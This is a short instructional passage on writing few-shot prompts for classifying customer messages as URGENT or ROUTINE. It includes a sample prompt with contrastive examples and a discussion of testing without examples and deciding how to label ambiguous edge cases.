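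```
Label each customer message URGENT or ROUTINE.
URGENT means the customer cannot use the service at all.

"The app won't open since this morning" -> URGENT
"The app won't open the colour menu since this morning" -> ROUTINE
"The app won't open the login page since this morning" -> URGENT
[new message] ->
```

The company should also test the first two lines without any examples. A strong model may need only the definition, and then the examples don't meet OpenAI's criterion of correcting a measured gap. Some messages will be hard to classify with or without examples. "The app won't open the payments page" is routine by the definition, but a customer with a bill due today might disagree. The company has to decide how to label that message before it can write an example or score an answer.
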